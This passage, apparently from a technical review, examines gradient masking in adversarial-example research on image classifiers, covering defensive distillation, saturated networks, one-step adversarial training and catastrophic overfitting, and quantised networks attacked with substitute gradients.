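The Carlini–Wagner distances also rose more on CIFAR-10 than on MNIST. The distilled CIFAR-10 boundary was further away under two attacks that use different signals, which makes a real shift more likely. The two results aren't fully independent, because Brendel and colleagues used Carlini and Wagner's code and training procedure. On MNIST, Carlini and Wagner varied the temperature from 1 to 100 and found practically no correlation between temperature and average distance (−0.05). They reported no such test for CIFAR-10.

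Dividing the logits by the scale factor makes FGSM work again in the toy model. It did not on real distilled networks, which doesn't fit the simple account of saturation, and Carlini and Wagner wrote that they could not explain why. The student's logits may also be curved near the training images, so that the gradient gives a poor direction for a single large step even when its size is normal. This curvature would be a second kind of masking in addition to the zero gradients, but Carlini and Wagner did not test for it.

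Distilled networks still have adversarial examples that one FGSM step can reach. In *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, the attacker queries the distilled network for labels, trains an undistilled substitute on them and runs FGSM on the substitute. FGSM failed when it used the distilled network's own gradients, but images made on the substitute fooled the distilled network at all three temperatures tested (5, 10 and 100).

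Carlini and Wagner showed that ordinary transfer also works if the attacker makes examples that the first network misclassifies by a wide margin. Nearly all such examples fooled a second ordinary network once the wrong class's logit in the first network led by about 20, and fooled a distilled network once it led by 40.

By 2017, few researchers still supported the defence. The follow-up paper *Extending Defensive Distillation* (2017) accepts that attackers can evade the original method and proposes a variant. Chen and colleagues later tested HopSkipJump on distilled models and found that distillation had little effect on the number of queries the attack needed.

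### Saturated hidden units

Distillation saturates the softmax at the end of the network. Nayebi and Ganguli (2017), in *Biologically inspired protection of deep networks from adversarial attacks*, also saturated the layers before it. They took the idea from nerve cells, whose branches often behave like switches instead of adding up many small signals. During training, they penalised each hidden unit's distance from the flat parts of its response curve. The sigmoid, 1/(1+e⁻ʰ) for an input h, is flat where its output is close to 0 or 1. A ReLU is flat wherever its input is negative.

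Nayebi and Ganguli's saturated sigmoid network kept 94.4 per cent accuracy under FGSM on MNIST with ε = 0.25. An ordinary sigmoid network's accuracy fell to zero, and one trained on FGSM examples kept 81.7 per cent. Iterative attacks aimed at a chosen class also often failed against the saturated network. In the most extreme case, they ran one for 30 million steps without success.

They attributed part of this robustness to the shape of the network's output, which hardly changes over long distances between images and then jumps where one class gives way to another. A gradient-based attack has trouble crossing such a plateau, but the plateau's flatness doesn't indicate how close the jump is. They also argued that the saturated networks' weights, a few large and many tiny, could increase the distance to the boundary. In a linear classifier, the L∞ distance to the boundary is the margin divided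 by the L1 norm of the weights, and concentrating the weights in this way lowers that norm for a given L2 norm.

In *Comment on "Biologically inspired protection of deep networks from adversarial attacks"* (2017), Brendel and Bethge trained their own saturated networks. More than 98 per cent of the gradient's components in the sigmoid network were exactly zero, and the rest were sixteen orders of magnitude smaller than in an ordinary network. For 97.9 per cent of the images, every component was zero, so FGSM left the image unchanged. It succeeded on 62 per cent of the remaining images.

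Attacking the logits directly wouldn't be enough here, because the signal disappears before it gets back to the pixels. Brendel and Bethge instead made the sigmoids less steep while computing the gradient. Suppose a unit has an input of 200. Its slope is about 10⁻⁸⁷, which 32-bit arithmetic rounds to zero. Multiplying the input by 0.05 changes the output only from 1 to 0.99995, but raises the slope to about 0.00005, which is easily large enough to use. They computed FGSM images on the softened network and tested them on the original one:

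| Saturated network | No attack | Ordinary FGSM | FGSM with stabilised gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sigmoid | 97.2% | 96.6% | 1.7% |
| ReLU | 98.1% | 98.0% | 8.4% |

In the ReLU network, the softmax had saturated, so the fix was to scale down the last layer's output, much as Carlini and Wagner had divided the logits by the temperature T.

Since one step fooled both networks on most images, the boundary must have been within the budget all along on those images. Any benefit from the concentrated weights was too small to prevent this. Brendel and Bethge didn't have the original code and could not rule out differences between their networks and those of Nayebi and Ganguli, so they concluded only that the original robustness might come from numerical limits.

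### Zero gradients without a defence

A loss can become flat without anyone trying to protect the model. In *Busting the Paper Ballot*, Mahmood, Verma and colleagues (2025) trained classifiers to decide whether a voter had filled in a bubble on a scanned ballot. The task is easy, and several of the networks became almost completely certain of their answers. As far as Mahmood and colleagues know, all earlier reports of gradient masking involved defences.

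The first model attacked was a ResNet-20 trained only on clearly filled and clearly empty bubbles. In PGD attacks on 1,000 images it classified correctly, the gradient was exactly zero at the first step for every image.

Two similar-looking marks show how large the logits must be for the gradient to become zero. The first had logits of 49.2 and −48.6, so the wrong class's probability was about 3.4 × 10⁻⁴³. In 32-bit arithmetic, numbers this small can be stored only at reduced precision, and many programs treat them as zero. The gradient for this mark was zero. The second mark had logits of 18.5 and −18.1 and a wrong-class probability of about 1.3 × 10⁻¹⁶, and its gradient was not zero. Some graphics processors use a coarser number format inside the network, which can produce more zeros. Mahmood and colleagues did not test 64-bit arithmetic.

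Mahmood and colleagues then changed the loss to the margin itself. Croce and Hein had proposed dividing the margin by the gap between the highest and third-highest logits, but a model with two classes has no third logit. The table gives ResNet-20's accuracy under APGD, Croce and Hein's version of PGD that adjusts its own step size. "Borderline marks" are artificial marks that lie close to the dividing line between filled and empty.

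| Training images | Loss attacked | ε = 4/255 | ε = 16/255 | ε = 64/255 | ε = 255/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear bubbles only | cross-entropy | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| | margin | 100% | 99.5% | 50.0% | 0% |
| Clear bubbles and borderline marks | cross-entropy | 16.8% | 64.7% | 64.5% | 64.4% |
| | margin | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

At ε = 255/255 the attacker can replace the image with any other, so 100 per cent accuracy must mean that the attack failed. The network that had also learned from borderline marks was not robust at all, since the margin attack fooled it on every image at the smallest budget, but the attack using cross-entropy did not reveal this.

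The network trained only on clear bubbles had useless gradients, but the attack that avoided them still found almost nothing at ε = 16/255. This suggests that the network really was hard to fool with small changes, and that the cross-entropy attack gave nearly the right answer, even though it failed because the gradients were zero. A zero gradient therefore doesn't show whether a model is robust or fragile.

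Changing the loss made little difference on models whose loss had not become flat. For the linear classifier, a support vector machine, the two losses gave identical results at every budget.

The FGSM results for the network trained on clear bubbles are harder to explain. Using cross-entropy, FGSM reduced its accuracy to 50 per cent at ε = 64/255 and to zero at 255/255, the same as the margin attack, while PGD on the same loss left it at 100 per cent. If the gradient at the original image had been exactly zero, FGSM would not have changed the image. Mahmood and colleagues don't explain the discrepancy. Their FGSM program may have computed the gradient slightly differently, which can be enough to keep such small values from rounding to zero and losing their sign.

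## Models trained on one-step attacks

After a network is trained on FGSM images, its gradient stays large, but a single step along it rarely causes a mistake, while several smaller steps still do. Distilled and saturated networks, by contrast, can stop both FGSM and the iterative method, because both attacks need a gradient and the computed gradient is zero.

Goodfellow and colleagues tried this training in the paper that introduced FGSM. They trained a maxout network to minimise the average of its loss on each original image and its loss on the FGSM version:

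$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,J(x, y) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,J\big(x + \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x J(x,y)),\, y\big)$$

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* describes recomputing the FGSM images throughout training, so that they always targeted the network's current weights. On MNIST, this cut the error on FGSM images from 89.4 to 17.9 per cent. Networks trained with random noise of the same size still misclassified 86 to 90 per cent of FGSM images.

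FGSM images made on the ordinary network fooled the trained network on 19.6 per cent of digits, slightly more than images made using the trained network's own gradient. Later experiments found much larger gaps.

### One step and many steps on ImageNet

Kurakin and colleagues applied the idea to Inception v3 on ImageNet. They replaced half the images in each training batch with one-step adversarial images aimed at the least likely class, and drew ε at random between 0 and 16 for each one. These are the accuracies at ε = 8:

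| Attack | Ordinary network | Trained network |
|---|---|---|
| None | 78.4% | 77.6% |
| One step, least likely class | 27.2% | 74.5% |
| Iterative, least likely class | 1.8% | 3.0% |
| Basic iterative | 26.4% | 23.5% |

The network trained on one-step attacks resisted the one-step attack almost completely, but its accuracy fell to 3 per cent under the iterative form of the same attack, with the same loss and budget. Under the basic iterative attack, it was three points less accurate than the ordinary network, although about one of those points matches its lower accuracy on unaltered images.

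Training on one-step attacks may have moved the decision boundary a little. At ε = 2, accuracy rose only from 23.3 to 29.1 per cent under the iterative least-likely-class attack, but from 30.8 to 73.5 per cent under the one-step attack.

### Label leaking

When Kurakin and colleagues trained on ordinary FGSM images instead, the results looked too good. The network correctly classified 88.7 per cent of images altered by FGSM at ε = 8, compared with 76.6 per cent of unaltered images.

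They called this label leaking. FGSM uses the true label to compute its gradient, so the change it makes depends on that label. In the linear two-pixel model, FGSM lowers a and raises b for every image of the first class, and does the opposite for the second. A network that can detect these patterns can identify the class from them alone, even for an image it would otherwise misclassify.

Label leaking disappeared when the attack did not use the true label. It also disappeared with iterative attacks, presumably because their changes are less predictable. Kurakin and colleagues therefore advised against measuring robustness with FGSM and suggested using the network's predicted label instead of the true one. They also found leaking in the MNIST network from 2014, but at ε = 0.3 it affected only 79 of 10,000 digits, which is easy to miss among the many digits the network still misclassified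 under attack.

Using the true label made a large difference in training too. In a shorter set of runs, a network trained with ordinary FGSM kept 85.3 per cent accuracy under FGSM at ε = 8. A network trained with the predicted label instead kept 40.9 per cent, barely better than the 37.9 per cent of a network with no adversarial training. But label leaking can't explain all of the resistance, because the network in the table above withstood a one-step attack that never uses the true label.

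### A pocket on the attack's path

A curved margin can also defeat a single step. Let t be the size of the L∞ change along the FGSM direction, and suppose that the margin along this line is

$$1 - 60t(1 - 10t)$$

At the original image the margin is 1 and its slope is −60. A linear estimate therefore predicts a margin of −5 after a full step of t = 0.1. But the margin curves back up:

| t | Margin | Label |
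|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | right |
| 0.0125 | 0.34 | right |
| 0.025 | −0.125 | wrong |
| 0.05 | −0.5 | wrong |
| 0.1 | 1 | right |

FGSM with ε = 0.1 steps over the pocket of wrong labels and ends with the same margin it started with. The iterative method with steps of 0.025 is inside the pocket after one step. If it stays on this line, its second step reaches the point where the margin is lowest and its slope is zero.

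An attacker who sees only labels can find the edge of the pocket by binary search, given a starting point inside it. From t = 0.05, the search tests 0.025 (wrong label), then 0.0125 (right label), and converges on t ≈ 0.021. A straight margin with the same initial slope, 1 − 60t, would reach zero at t ≈ 0.017. The curve moves the nearest boundary on this line by only 0.004, yet it makes FGSM fail at ε = 0.1.

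A label-only attack can also miss the pocket of misclassified images. Sign-OPT tests each new direction at only one distance. If that distance were 0.1, the model would return the correct label and the attack would treat the direction as a bad one.

A network trained on FGSM images can seem robust to the largest allowed change but fail on smaller ones. Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli (2021), in *Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Adversarial Training*, trained a CIFAR-10 network on FGSM images with ε = 8/255. By epoch 14 of 200, its accuracy was lowest at about 20 per cent of the full FGSM step and rose for longer steps. *Stable and Efficient Adversarial Training through Local Linearization* (2022) describes the same pattern, which it calls decision boundary distortion.

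Training with several step lengths ε can remove such a pocket. Kurakin and colleagues drew ε at random because networks trained at one fixed ε became robust only at that value. Their network's accuracy under one-step attacks stayed between 73.5 and 74.5 per cent at every ε from 2 to 16, so it can't have had large pockets along the one-step path. The iterative attacks must have found adversarial examples in other directions.

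### Why training can favour a misleading gradient

Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017), in *Ensemble Adversarial Training*, explained how this happens. One-step training lowers the loss at the images that the attack produces, but the network's weights also determine which images those are. The loss on them can be low because no nearby image has a high loss. It can also be low because the gradient leads the attack away from the images that do:

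$$J(x_{\text{FGSM}}, y) \;\ll\; \max_{\|x' - x\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} J(x', y)$$

Tramèr and colleagues call this second outcome a degenerate minimum. The training loss can't distinguish it from real robustness.

"Ensemble Adversarial Training: Attacks and Defenses" compared an ordinary Inception v3 network with one that Kurakin and colleagues had trained on one-step attacks. The ratio of the one-step loss to the loss found by an iterative attack was 19 per cent on the ordinary network and 7 per cent on the network trained on attacks. The average cosine between the one-step and multi-step perturbations fell from 0.13 to 0.02. The average length of the gradient rose from 0.10 to 0.17, so the loss was curved, not flat as in a distilled network.

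The error rates below, for a budget of 16/256, support the same account. Both networks misclassified 22 per cent of unaltered images.

| Attack | Ordinary Inception v3 | Trained Inception v3 |
|---|---|---|
| One step, own gradient | 69.6% | 26.6% |
| One step, gradient from Inception v4 | 43.8% | 36.3% |
| One step, gradient from Inception ResNet v2 | 42.1% | 35.2% |
| Random step, then one gradient step | 80.0% | 64.8% |
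| Two gradient steps | 86.3% | 58.3% |

An attacker who uses another model's gradient does much worse against the ordinary network than one who uses the network's own, but does better against the trained network. Training made the network respond less to the attack, and it also weakened the attack itself, since the trained network's gradient was a poor source of attacks on other models too. Images made with that gradient fooled Inception v4 31.1 per cent of the time, compared with 39.2 per cent for images made on the ordinary Inception v3.

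### Starting with a random step

The fourth attack in the table moves every pixel up or down at random by half the budget, computes the gradient at the changed image, and uses the other half for an ordinary one-step attack. Tramèr and colleagues designed it to escape the sharply curved region around the original image.

A random start can help in the rippled two-pixel model, where FGSM moves b the wrong way. After a random change of 0.05 in either direction, the margin's slope along b is about −2.6, and the gradient step correctly raises b. With ε = 0.1, one of the four possible random starts leads to the adversarial example at (0.5, 0.4), which FGSM never finds.

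The random version also takes a shorter gradient step, which alone would succeed on the curved margin above. But the shorter step doesn't seem to explain the result here, since shortening it had made almost no difference on the trained Inception v3. On this network, a random step followed by a gradient step beat two gradient steps, so the gradient at the original image was less useful as a first step than a random direction. On a trained Inception ResNet v2, two gradient steps did better, with an error rate of 41.6 per cent compared with 37.5 per cent for the random version.

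Training on the randomised attack did not solve the problem. On MNIST, a network trained this way kept over 90 per cent accuracy under that attack, but only 18 per cent under PGD with 20 steps.

### Ensemble adversarial training

Tramèr and colleagues instead added adversarial images made on other, fixed networks. The network being trained doesn't affect these images, so it can't lower its loss by making them weaker. In each batch, the adversarial images came either from the network being trained or from one of several networks trained beforehand.

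They tested the result with 20 attacks transferred from networks not used in the training. The table gives the error rate under the worst of these attacks.

| Network | No attack | One step, own gradient | Worst transferred attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v3, ordinary | 22.0% | 69.6% | 51.2% |
| Inception v3, one-step training | 22.0% | 26.6% | 40.8% |
| Inception v3, ensemble training | 24.2% | 43.3% | 33.4% |
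| Inception ResNet v2, one-step training | 19.8% | 21.4% | 34.5% |
| Inception ResNet v2, ensemble training | 20.2% | 26.0% | 27.0% |

Ensemble training made both networks harder to fool with transferred images but easier to fool with their own gradients, which had become more informative. For the Inception v3 in the table, the ratio of one-step loss to iterative loss recovered from 7 to 18 per cent, and two gradient steps again beat the random-step attack.

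The networks remained vulnerable to iterative attacks using their own gradients, with error rates similar to those after one-step training. The training therefore protected mainly against attackers without access to the network, and this protection depended partly on the iterative attacks of the time transferring poorly between networks. The Inception ResNet v2 still finished first of 70 entries in the first development round of a 2017 competition in which attackers submitted their images without access to the defending networks.

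### Catastrophic overfitting

By 2018, most researchers considered FGSM training ineffective against strong attacks. In *Fast is Better than Free*, Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020) found that it can work for much of a training run and then fail abruptly, which they called catastrophic overfitting. The network overfits to the attack rather than to the training images, and its accuracy against PGD collapses even on the training set.

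*Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* (Andriushchenko and Flammarion, 2020) tracks a CIFAR-10 model trained on a one-step attack with ε = 8/255. Around epoch 23, the model's accuracy under PGD fell from 40.1 per cent to zero, while its accuracy under FGSM jumped from 43.5 to 86.7 per cent. Until then, the average PGD loss had never been more than 5 per cent above the FGSM loss, so a single step had been nearly as effective as many.

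Small changes to the training decide whether a run collapses. Wong and colleagues compared several versions of FGSM training on CIFAR-10, measuring robust accuracy with 50 steps of PGD and ten restarts:

| Training attack | Accuracy, no attack | Accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM from the original image | 85.2% | 0.0% |
| The same, stopped before the collapse | 71.1% | 38.9% |
| FGSM from a random start, step 8/255 | 85.3% | 44.0% |
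| FGSM from a random start, step 10/255 | 83.8% | 46.1% |
| FGSM from a random start, step 16/255 | 86.1% | 0.0% |
| PGD with seven steps | 82.5% | 50.7% |

Wong and colleagues choose a random start from the whole perturbation budget, unlike Tramèr and colleagues, and then take a longer gradient step. Training took about 12 minutes, compared with 69 for training on seven-step attacks.

One-step training that avoids the collapse can produce real robustness. Wong and colleagues tested small MNIST networks with an exact method that proves whether any adversarial example exists within a perturbation budget, so the results don't depend on the strength of an attack. At ε = 0.1, the method certified 96.8 per cent of images as robust for a network trained with randomised FGSM and 96.7 per cent for one trained with PGD.

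### Competing explanations

Wong and colleagues suspected that networks collapse because the FGSM examples they train on vary too little. When FGSM starts from the original image, it changes each pixel by exactly ε, up or down, or leaves it alone, so the network may become robust only to changes of those sizes. Consistent with this, PGD attacks on a collapsed network tended to change pixels by amounts between those values.

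Andriushchenko and Flammarion tested this by training on PGD images after pushing every pixel's change out to +ε or −ε. Robust accuracy was 50.6 per cent, compared with 50.5 for normal PGD training. The changes evidently don't need to vary in size if the attack finds good directions.

They argued that the collapse happened because the loss was no longer close to linear. Their measure, gradient alignment, is the cosine between the gradient at an image and the gradient at a random point within the budget. It equals 1 for a linear loss, and in their run it fell from 0.95 to 0.05 within an epoch. On this view, a random start helps because clipping shortens the total change, and a linear estimate is more accurate over a short distance. With a random start and a step of 10/255, the typical change per pixel is about 7/255. Plain FGSM with a step of 7/255 reached 45.4 per cent, against 45.6 with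 the random start, when both runs stopped early.

de Jorge, Bibi and colleagues (2022), in *Make Some Noise*, showed that length can't be the whole explanation. Their method, N-FGSM, adds noise of up to 2ε to each pixel, takes a full FGSM step from there, and doesn't clip the result. If the noise is independent of the gradient's signs, the typical change per pixel is about 1.5ε, well above FGSM's ε, yet the training did not collapse in their experiments. The loss also stayed smooth, so their result is compatible with the idea that a loss of local linearity is what matters. Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli had already found that leaving out the clipping helped. In their tests it raised robust accuracy from 43.6 to 47.6 per cent.

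The cause of the loss's curvature is less clear. In a network with only four filters, Andriushchenko and Flammarion traced the curvature to one filter, which had turned into an edge detector that amplifies noise. Removing it raised the gradient alignment from 0.08 to 0.71. They couldn't find a comparable filter in deep networks.

The collapse seems to cause the pocket along the FGSM path. Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli restarted training just before a collapse and examined the network batch by batch. PGD accuracy started to fall after about 140 batches and reached zero by batch 392. During that time, FGSM steps of every length became ineffective. Short steps started to fool the network more often than long ones only after that. Training with a single step of DeepFool also collapsed, but it didn't create such a pocket. The attack's changes became too small instead.

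Other papers examine which images set off the failure and what the network learns from them. *Fast Adversarial Training with Adaptive Step Size* (2022) trained networks on separate subsets of CIFAR-10 and found that, as the step size increased, the networks trained on images with large gradients collapsed first. *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) compares the perturbation to a backdoor trigger, a planted pattern that makes a network give a particular answer. This resembles label leaking, in which the network also responds to the pattern the attack adds.

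Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, asked why training doesn't correct the failure. Pan saved a network's weights every 100 batches, together with their running average. Between two saved versions, accuracy under ten-step PGD fell from 44 to 11 per cent, while accuracy on unaltered images rose from 73 to 80 per cent. The averaged weights kept their robustness throughout. After the collapse, moving in a straight line from the averaged weights to the current ones removed 69 to 77 per cent of the robustness but changed the training loss by no more than 7.5 per cent. Because the loss differs so little, minimising it does almost nothing to move the weights back towards the average.

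Pan also reports that the collapsed end of the path did not have a lower training loss. This is surprising, because the jump in FGSM accuracy should have lowered the loss on FGSM images. It also makes it less clear how strongly training favours the degenerate minimum that Tramèr and colleagues described. Pan's training used heavy label smoothing, which keeps the loss fairly high even for correct answers and may hide some of the difference.

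Weak iterative attacks can also fail to reveal the collapse. In Pan's run, accuracy under PGD with three steps of 2/255 rose to 86 per cent while ten-step PGD was defeating the network.

### Remedies

A random start only postpones the problem. In the tests by Andriushchenko and Flammarion, it raised the largest usable ε from 6/255 to 9/255, and at 10/255 robust accuracy was zero. Their own remedy, GradAlign, adds a penalty when the gradients at x and at a random nearby point x + η disagree:

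$$1 - \cos\big(\nabla_x J(x,y),\; \nabla_x J(x+\eta,y)\big)$$

It prevented the collapse even at ε = 32/255, but training took about three times as long as with plain FGSM. N-FGSM achieved similar robustness without the extra training time. *SORA* lists other remedies that choose a separate step size for each image, ignore very small gradient components, or start from perturbations saved earlier in training.

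*Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) links the collapse to gradients concentrated in a few pixels. It replaces FGSM's sign step with one based on another norm, which changes pixels with larger gradients more. When this step was combined with added noise and a penalty on changes in the network's output, there was no sign of a collapse in the reported CIFAR-10 results. The same recipe with an FGSM step collapsed in one of three runs, but three runs are too few to show how much the new step contributes.

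Pan's remedy resets the weights to their running average whenever validation accuracy under PGD falls more than 8 points below its best. Pan adds this reset to a training method that also penalises differences between the network's outputs for clean and adversarial images. Half of the CIFAR-10 runs collapsed without the reset. None of the four runs with it collapsed, but Pan points out that this result is consistent with a true collapse rate as high as 53 per cent. Three of the four runs never needed a reset. In the fourth, the final accuracy was 50.6 per cent with the 8-point threshold and 7.9 per cent with a 10-point threshold, which triggered the reset one epoch too late.

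The table gives accuracy under AutoAttack at ε = 8/255. Most figures come from the FastAT benchmark, which keeps the best version of the network from each run, so the plain FGSM figures do not represent a fully collapsed network. LIET is a 2025 method designed to eliminate label information, and NuAT penalises differences between clean and adversarial outputs across a whole batch.

| Training method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
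|---|---|---|
| Plain FGSM | 37.3% | 16.6% |
| FGSM, random start | 43.1% | 21.4% |
| N-FGSM | 47.8% | 24.9% |
| GradAlign | 48.0% | 25.4% |
| Step based on another norm, with noise and penalty | 49.6% | 26.4% |
| LIET | 50.0% | 26.6% |
| NuAT | 50.1% | 14.4% |
| Pan's method | 50.5% | 27.2% |
| Multi-step PGD | 44.3% | 21.4% |
| Multi-step PGD, averaged weights | 50.5% | 26.9% |

The best one-step methods now match multi-step training with averaged weights, and Pan's does so with about half the computation. The leading methods differ little, and NuAT's result on CIFAR-100 shows that success on one dataset doesn't guarantee success on another. Pan's reset was never triggered on CIFAR-100, so the result there is due to the underlying training method. The reset also doesn't fix plain FGSM training, because the averaged weights eventually drift too.

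### The missing label-only test

No published study seems to have run a label-only attack on a network trained only on plain FGSM images. Tramèr and colleagues left attacks that query the network to future work, and noted that their random-step attack would not work with labels alone. Chen and colleagues ran HopSkipJump on an adversarially trained network, and *RayS* (2020) tests several robust models, but neither study appears to include such a network.

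Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli used DeepFool to estimate the L2 distance from each image to the decision boundary, and found that the average fell suddenly at the collapse. A label-only attack that converges should therefore need smaller changes to the image after the collapse than before it, even though the model's accuracy against FGSM has risen sharply. Iterative attacks on the ImageNet network that Kurakin and colleagues trained suggest that its distances are close to those of an ordinary network.

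The measured accuracy would depend on the choice of label-only attack. In the *RayS* experiments, one robust model's accuracy was 87.1 per cent under Sign-OPT, 70.0 per cent under HopSkipJump and 44.5 per cent under RayS. If Sign-OPT alone failed against an FGSM-trained network, the network might still have adversarial examples well within the budget.

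## Quantised and randomised models

Engineers usually quantise a network, rounding its numbers, so that it fits on a small, cheap chip. Quantisation can remove the gradient that FGSM and the iterative method need, even when it isn't meant as a defence. It can also misdirect attacks that don't use gradients. Randomness can disrupt attacks more, because it can also make the labels unreliable.

### Rounding weights and rounding activations

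A network normally stores each weight in 32 bits, so storing it in 8 cuts the memory to a quarter. For a value x between 0 and 1, a common rule for rounding to n bits is

$$Q(x, n) = \frac{\mathrm{round}\big((2^n-1)\,x\big)}{2^n-1}$$

With two bits, the allowed values are 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1. One-bit networks usually allow only −1 and +1.

Rounding the weights replaces one set of constants with another. If the toy model's margin changed from 3a − 4b to 2.9a − 4.1b, the boundary would tilt slightly, but FGSM could still follow the gradient at every image.

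Activations are the numbers one layer passes to the next. They depend on the image, so rounding them makes the output change in steps. Suppose the toy model rounds each pixel to two bits before computing 3a − 4b. The input (0.6, 0.3) becomes (2/3, 1/3), with a margin of 2/3. A small change to either pixel leaves that margin the same, so the gradient is (0, 0). At a = 0.5 the rounded value jumps from 1/3 to 2/3, so the derivative doesn't exist there. *Breaking TinyML* (Huckelberry, Garavagno and colleagues, 2026) describes the same two problems, zero gradients and undefined derivatives, in 8-bit networks for microcontrollers.

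Rounding also moves the decision boundary. Lowering a to just under 0.5 gives the rounded input (1/3, 1/3) and a margin of −1/3, so the nearest misclassified input is 0.1 away in both norms, compared with 0.12 in L2 and 0.086 in L∞ without rounding. Unlike scaling the logits, rounding the activations changes both the boundary and the signal, which makes the experiments harder to interpret.

### Substitute gradients

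Designers of one-bit networks face the same problem in training, which also needs gradients. They usually solve it with the straight-through estimator. The network rounds as normal on the forward pass, but the backward pass treats the rounding step as if it had a slope of 1.

An attacker can also use this trick. In the two-bit toy model, it gives a margin gradient of (3, −4), so FGSM with ε = 0.11 moves the input to (0.49, 0.41). The model rounds both pixels to 1/3, which makes the margin −1/3.

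Athalye and colleagues turned the idea into a general attack, Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA). Suppose a defence first processes the image with a function g that has no useful derivative, then passes the result to an ordinary network f. If g(x) is close to x, the attacker can use

$$\nabla_x f(g(x)) \approx \nabla f \text{ evaluated at } g(x)$$

If g changes its input more than that, the attacker needs another smooth function that resembles g. The smooth function replaces g only on the backward pass. Using it on the forward pass too made the attack much weaker or useless against some defences, presumably because the attacker was then optimising against a different model. Each substitute gradient is slightly wrong, so BPDA often needs more steps than an attack with exact gradients.

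Athalye and colleagues tried BPDA and two related attacks on nine defences from a 2018 machine-learning conference, none of which came with a proof of robustness. Seven of the defences relied on making gradients hard to use. The attacks broke six of those seven completely and the other partly.

### One-bit networks on CIFAR-10

Bernhard, Moellic and Dutertre (2019), in *Impact of Low-bitwidth Quantization on the Adversarial Robustness for Embedded Neural Networks*, compared networks with only quantised weights to networks with quantised weights and activations. They kept the input layer and the last layer at full precision. FGSM, the iterative method (BIM) and Carlini–Wagner used straight-through gradients where activations were quantised. SPSA and ZOO are score-based attacks that estimate gradients from the model's outputs. The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10.

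| Attack | 32-bit | 1-bit weights only | 1-bit, both | 2-bit, both | 4-bit, both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 89% | 88% | 79% | 87% | 88% |
| FGSM | 12% | 11% | 66% | 19% | 18% |
| BIM | 7% | 7% | 66% | 6% | 6% |
| Carlini–Wagner | 3% | 5% | 11% | 6% | 5% |
| SPSA | 0% | 0% | 16% | 0% | 0% |
| ZOO | 0% | 0% | 56% | 83% | 73% |

Rounding the weights alone made almost no difference. The fully one-bit network looked robust when tested with FGSM and BIM, though its accuracy on unperturbed images was ten percentage points lower. But SPSA reduced its accuracy to 16 per cent within the same L∞ budget of about 0.03, so most of the images on which BIM failed did have adversarial examples within that budget.

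The Carlini–Wagner result is weaker evidence because that attack has no fixed limit on the size of the perturbation. On average, its successful images differed from the originals by 0.08 in L∞ and 0.78 in L2, compared with 0.58 in L2 on the 32-bit network. Either the decision boundary was farther from the originals or the attack had more trouble finding the nearest point on it.

ZOO is the surprise in the table. It never backpropagates, yet it failed on the two-bit network, where FGSM worked well. ZOO changes one pixel value at a time and estimates the slope as

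$$\frac{F(x + h e_i) - F(x - h e_i)}{2h}$$

where F is the attack's objective, e_i selects pixel i and h is a small number. On the two-bit toy model, take F to be the margin and h to be 0.01. At a = 0.6, both test images round to the same value, so the estimated slope along a is zero. At a = 0.505, they fall on opposite sides of a step. The margin differs by 1, and the estimate is 50 instead of about 3. Bernhard and colleagues give the same explanation for ZOO's failure on real networks.

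They suggest that SPSA works better because its method of estimating gradients suits noisy functions. SPSA also changes every pixel at once. On a CIFAR-10 image, changing all 3,072 values by h moves the image about 55 times as far as changing one value by h, so it is more likely that some activations will cross a quantisation step.

Rounding can also erase a small perturbation or enlarge a bigger one. In the toy model, lowering a from 0.6 to 0.51 doesn't change the rounded value, but lowering a to 0.49 changes it by a third. This may explain why *Breaking the Limits of Quantization-Aware Defenses* (2025) found that low-bit networks resisted gradient attacks at small budgets but lost accuracy faster as the budget grew.

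### Large logits in one-bit networks

BIM maximised the cross-entropy, while Carlini–Wagner and SPSA used differences between logits. BIM may therefore have failed because the softmax was saturated, as in a distilled network, and the comparison can't separate this from the effect of rounding. In *Attacking Binarized Neural Networks*, Galloway, Taylor and Moussa (2017) had already argued that one-bit networks resist some attacks better than ordinary ones, but warned that networks without scaling factors behave much like distilled ones.

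In *Improved Gradient based Adversarial Attacks for Quantized Networks*, Gupta and Ajanthan (2020) tested saturation directly by multiplying the logits by a positive constant before the softmax, leaving the network and its substitute gradients unchanged. One of their two rules for choosing the constant uses how strongly, on average, the network passes a signal from pixels to logits, and also keeps the true class's probability at least 0.01 below 1. The table shows accuracy on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255 under this rule.

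| Network | One-bit parts | FGSM | FGSM, rescaled | PGD | PGD, rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | weights | 40.5% | 3.5% | 27.0% | 0.0% |
| ResNet-18 | weights and activations | 40.8% | 19.5% | 8.6% | 0.03% |
| VGG-16 | weights | 57.6% | 4.0% | 47.3% | 0.0% |
| VGG-16 | weights and activations | 79.9% | 16.0% | 78.0% | 0.01% |

On VGG-16 with one-bit weights and activations, rescaling reduced accuracy under PGD from 78 per cent to almost zero. The straight-through gradient was good enough for the attack once the softmax no longer suppressed it. FGSM recovered less fully on networks with rounded activations, which is plausible if the substitute gradient's direction is only roughly right and the attack takes only one step.

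Networks with only their weights rounded looked robust in Gupta and Ajanthan's experiments, but not in those of Bernhard and colleagues. This is probably because Gupta and Ajanthan rounded the weights in every layer, including the last, which sets the size of the logits. On ImageNet, where designers usually leave the first and last layers unrounded and add scaling factors, Gupta and Ajanthan found that ordinary FGSM and PGD worked without correction.

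Score-based attacks were still somewhat less effective when the activations were rounded as well as the weights. Square Attack, which tries random square-shaped changes and keeps the useful ones, left the ResNet-18 with 21.5 per cent accuracy when both were rounded to one bit, and 0.4 per cent when only the weights were rounded.

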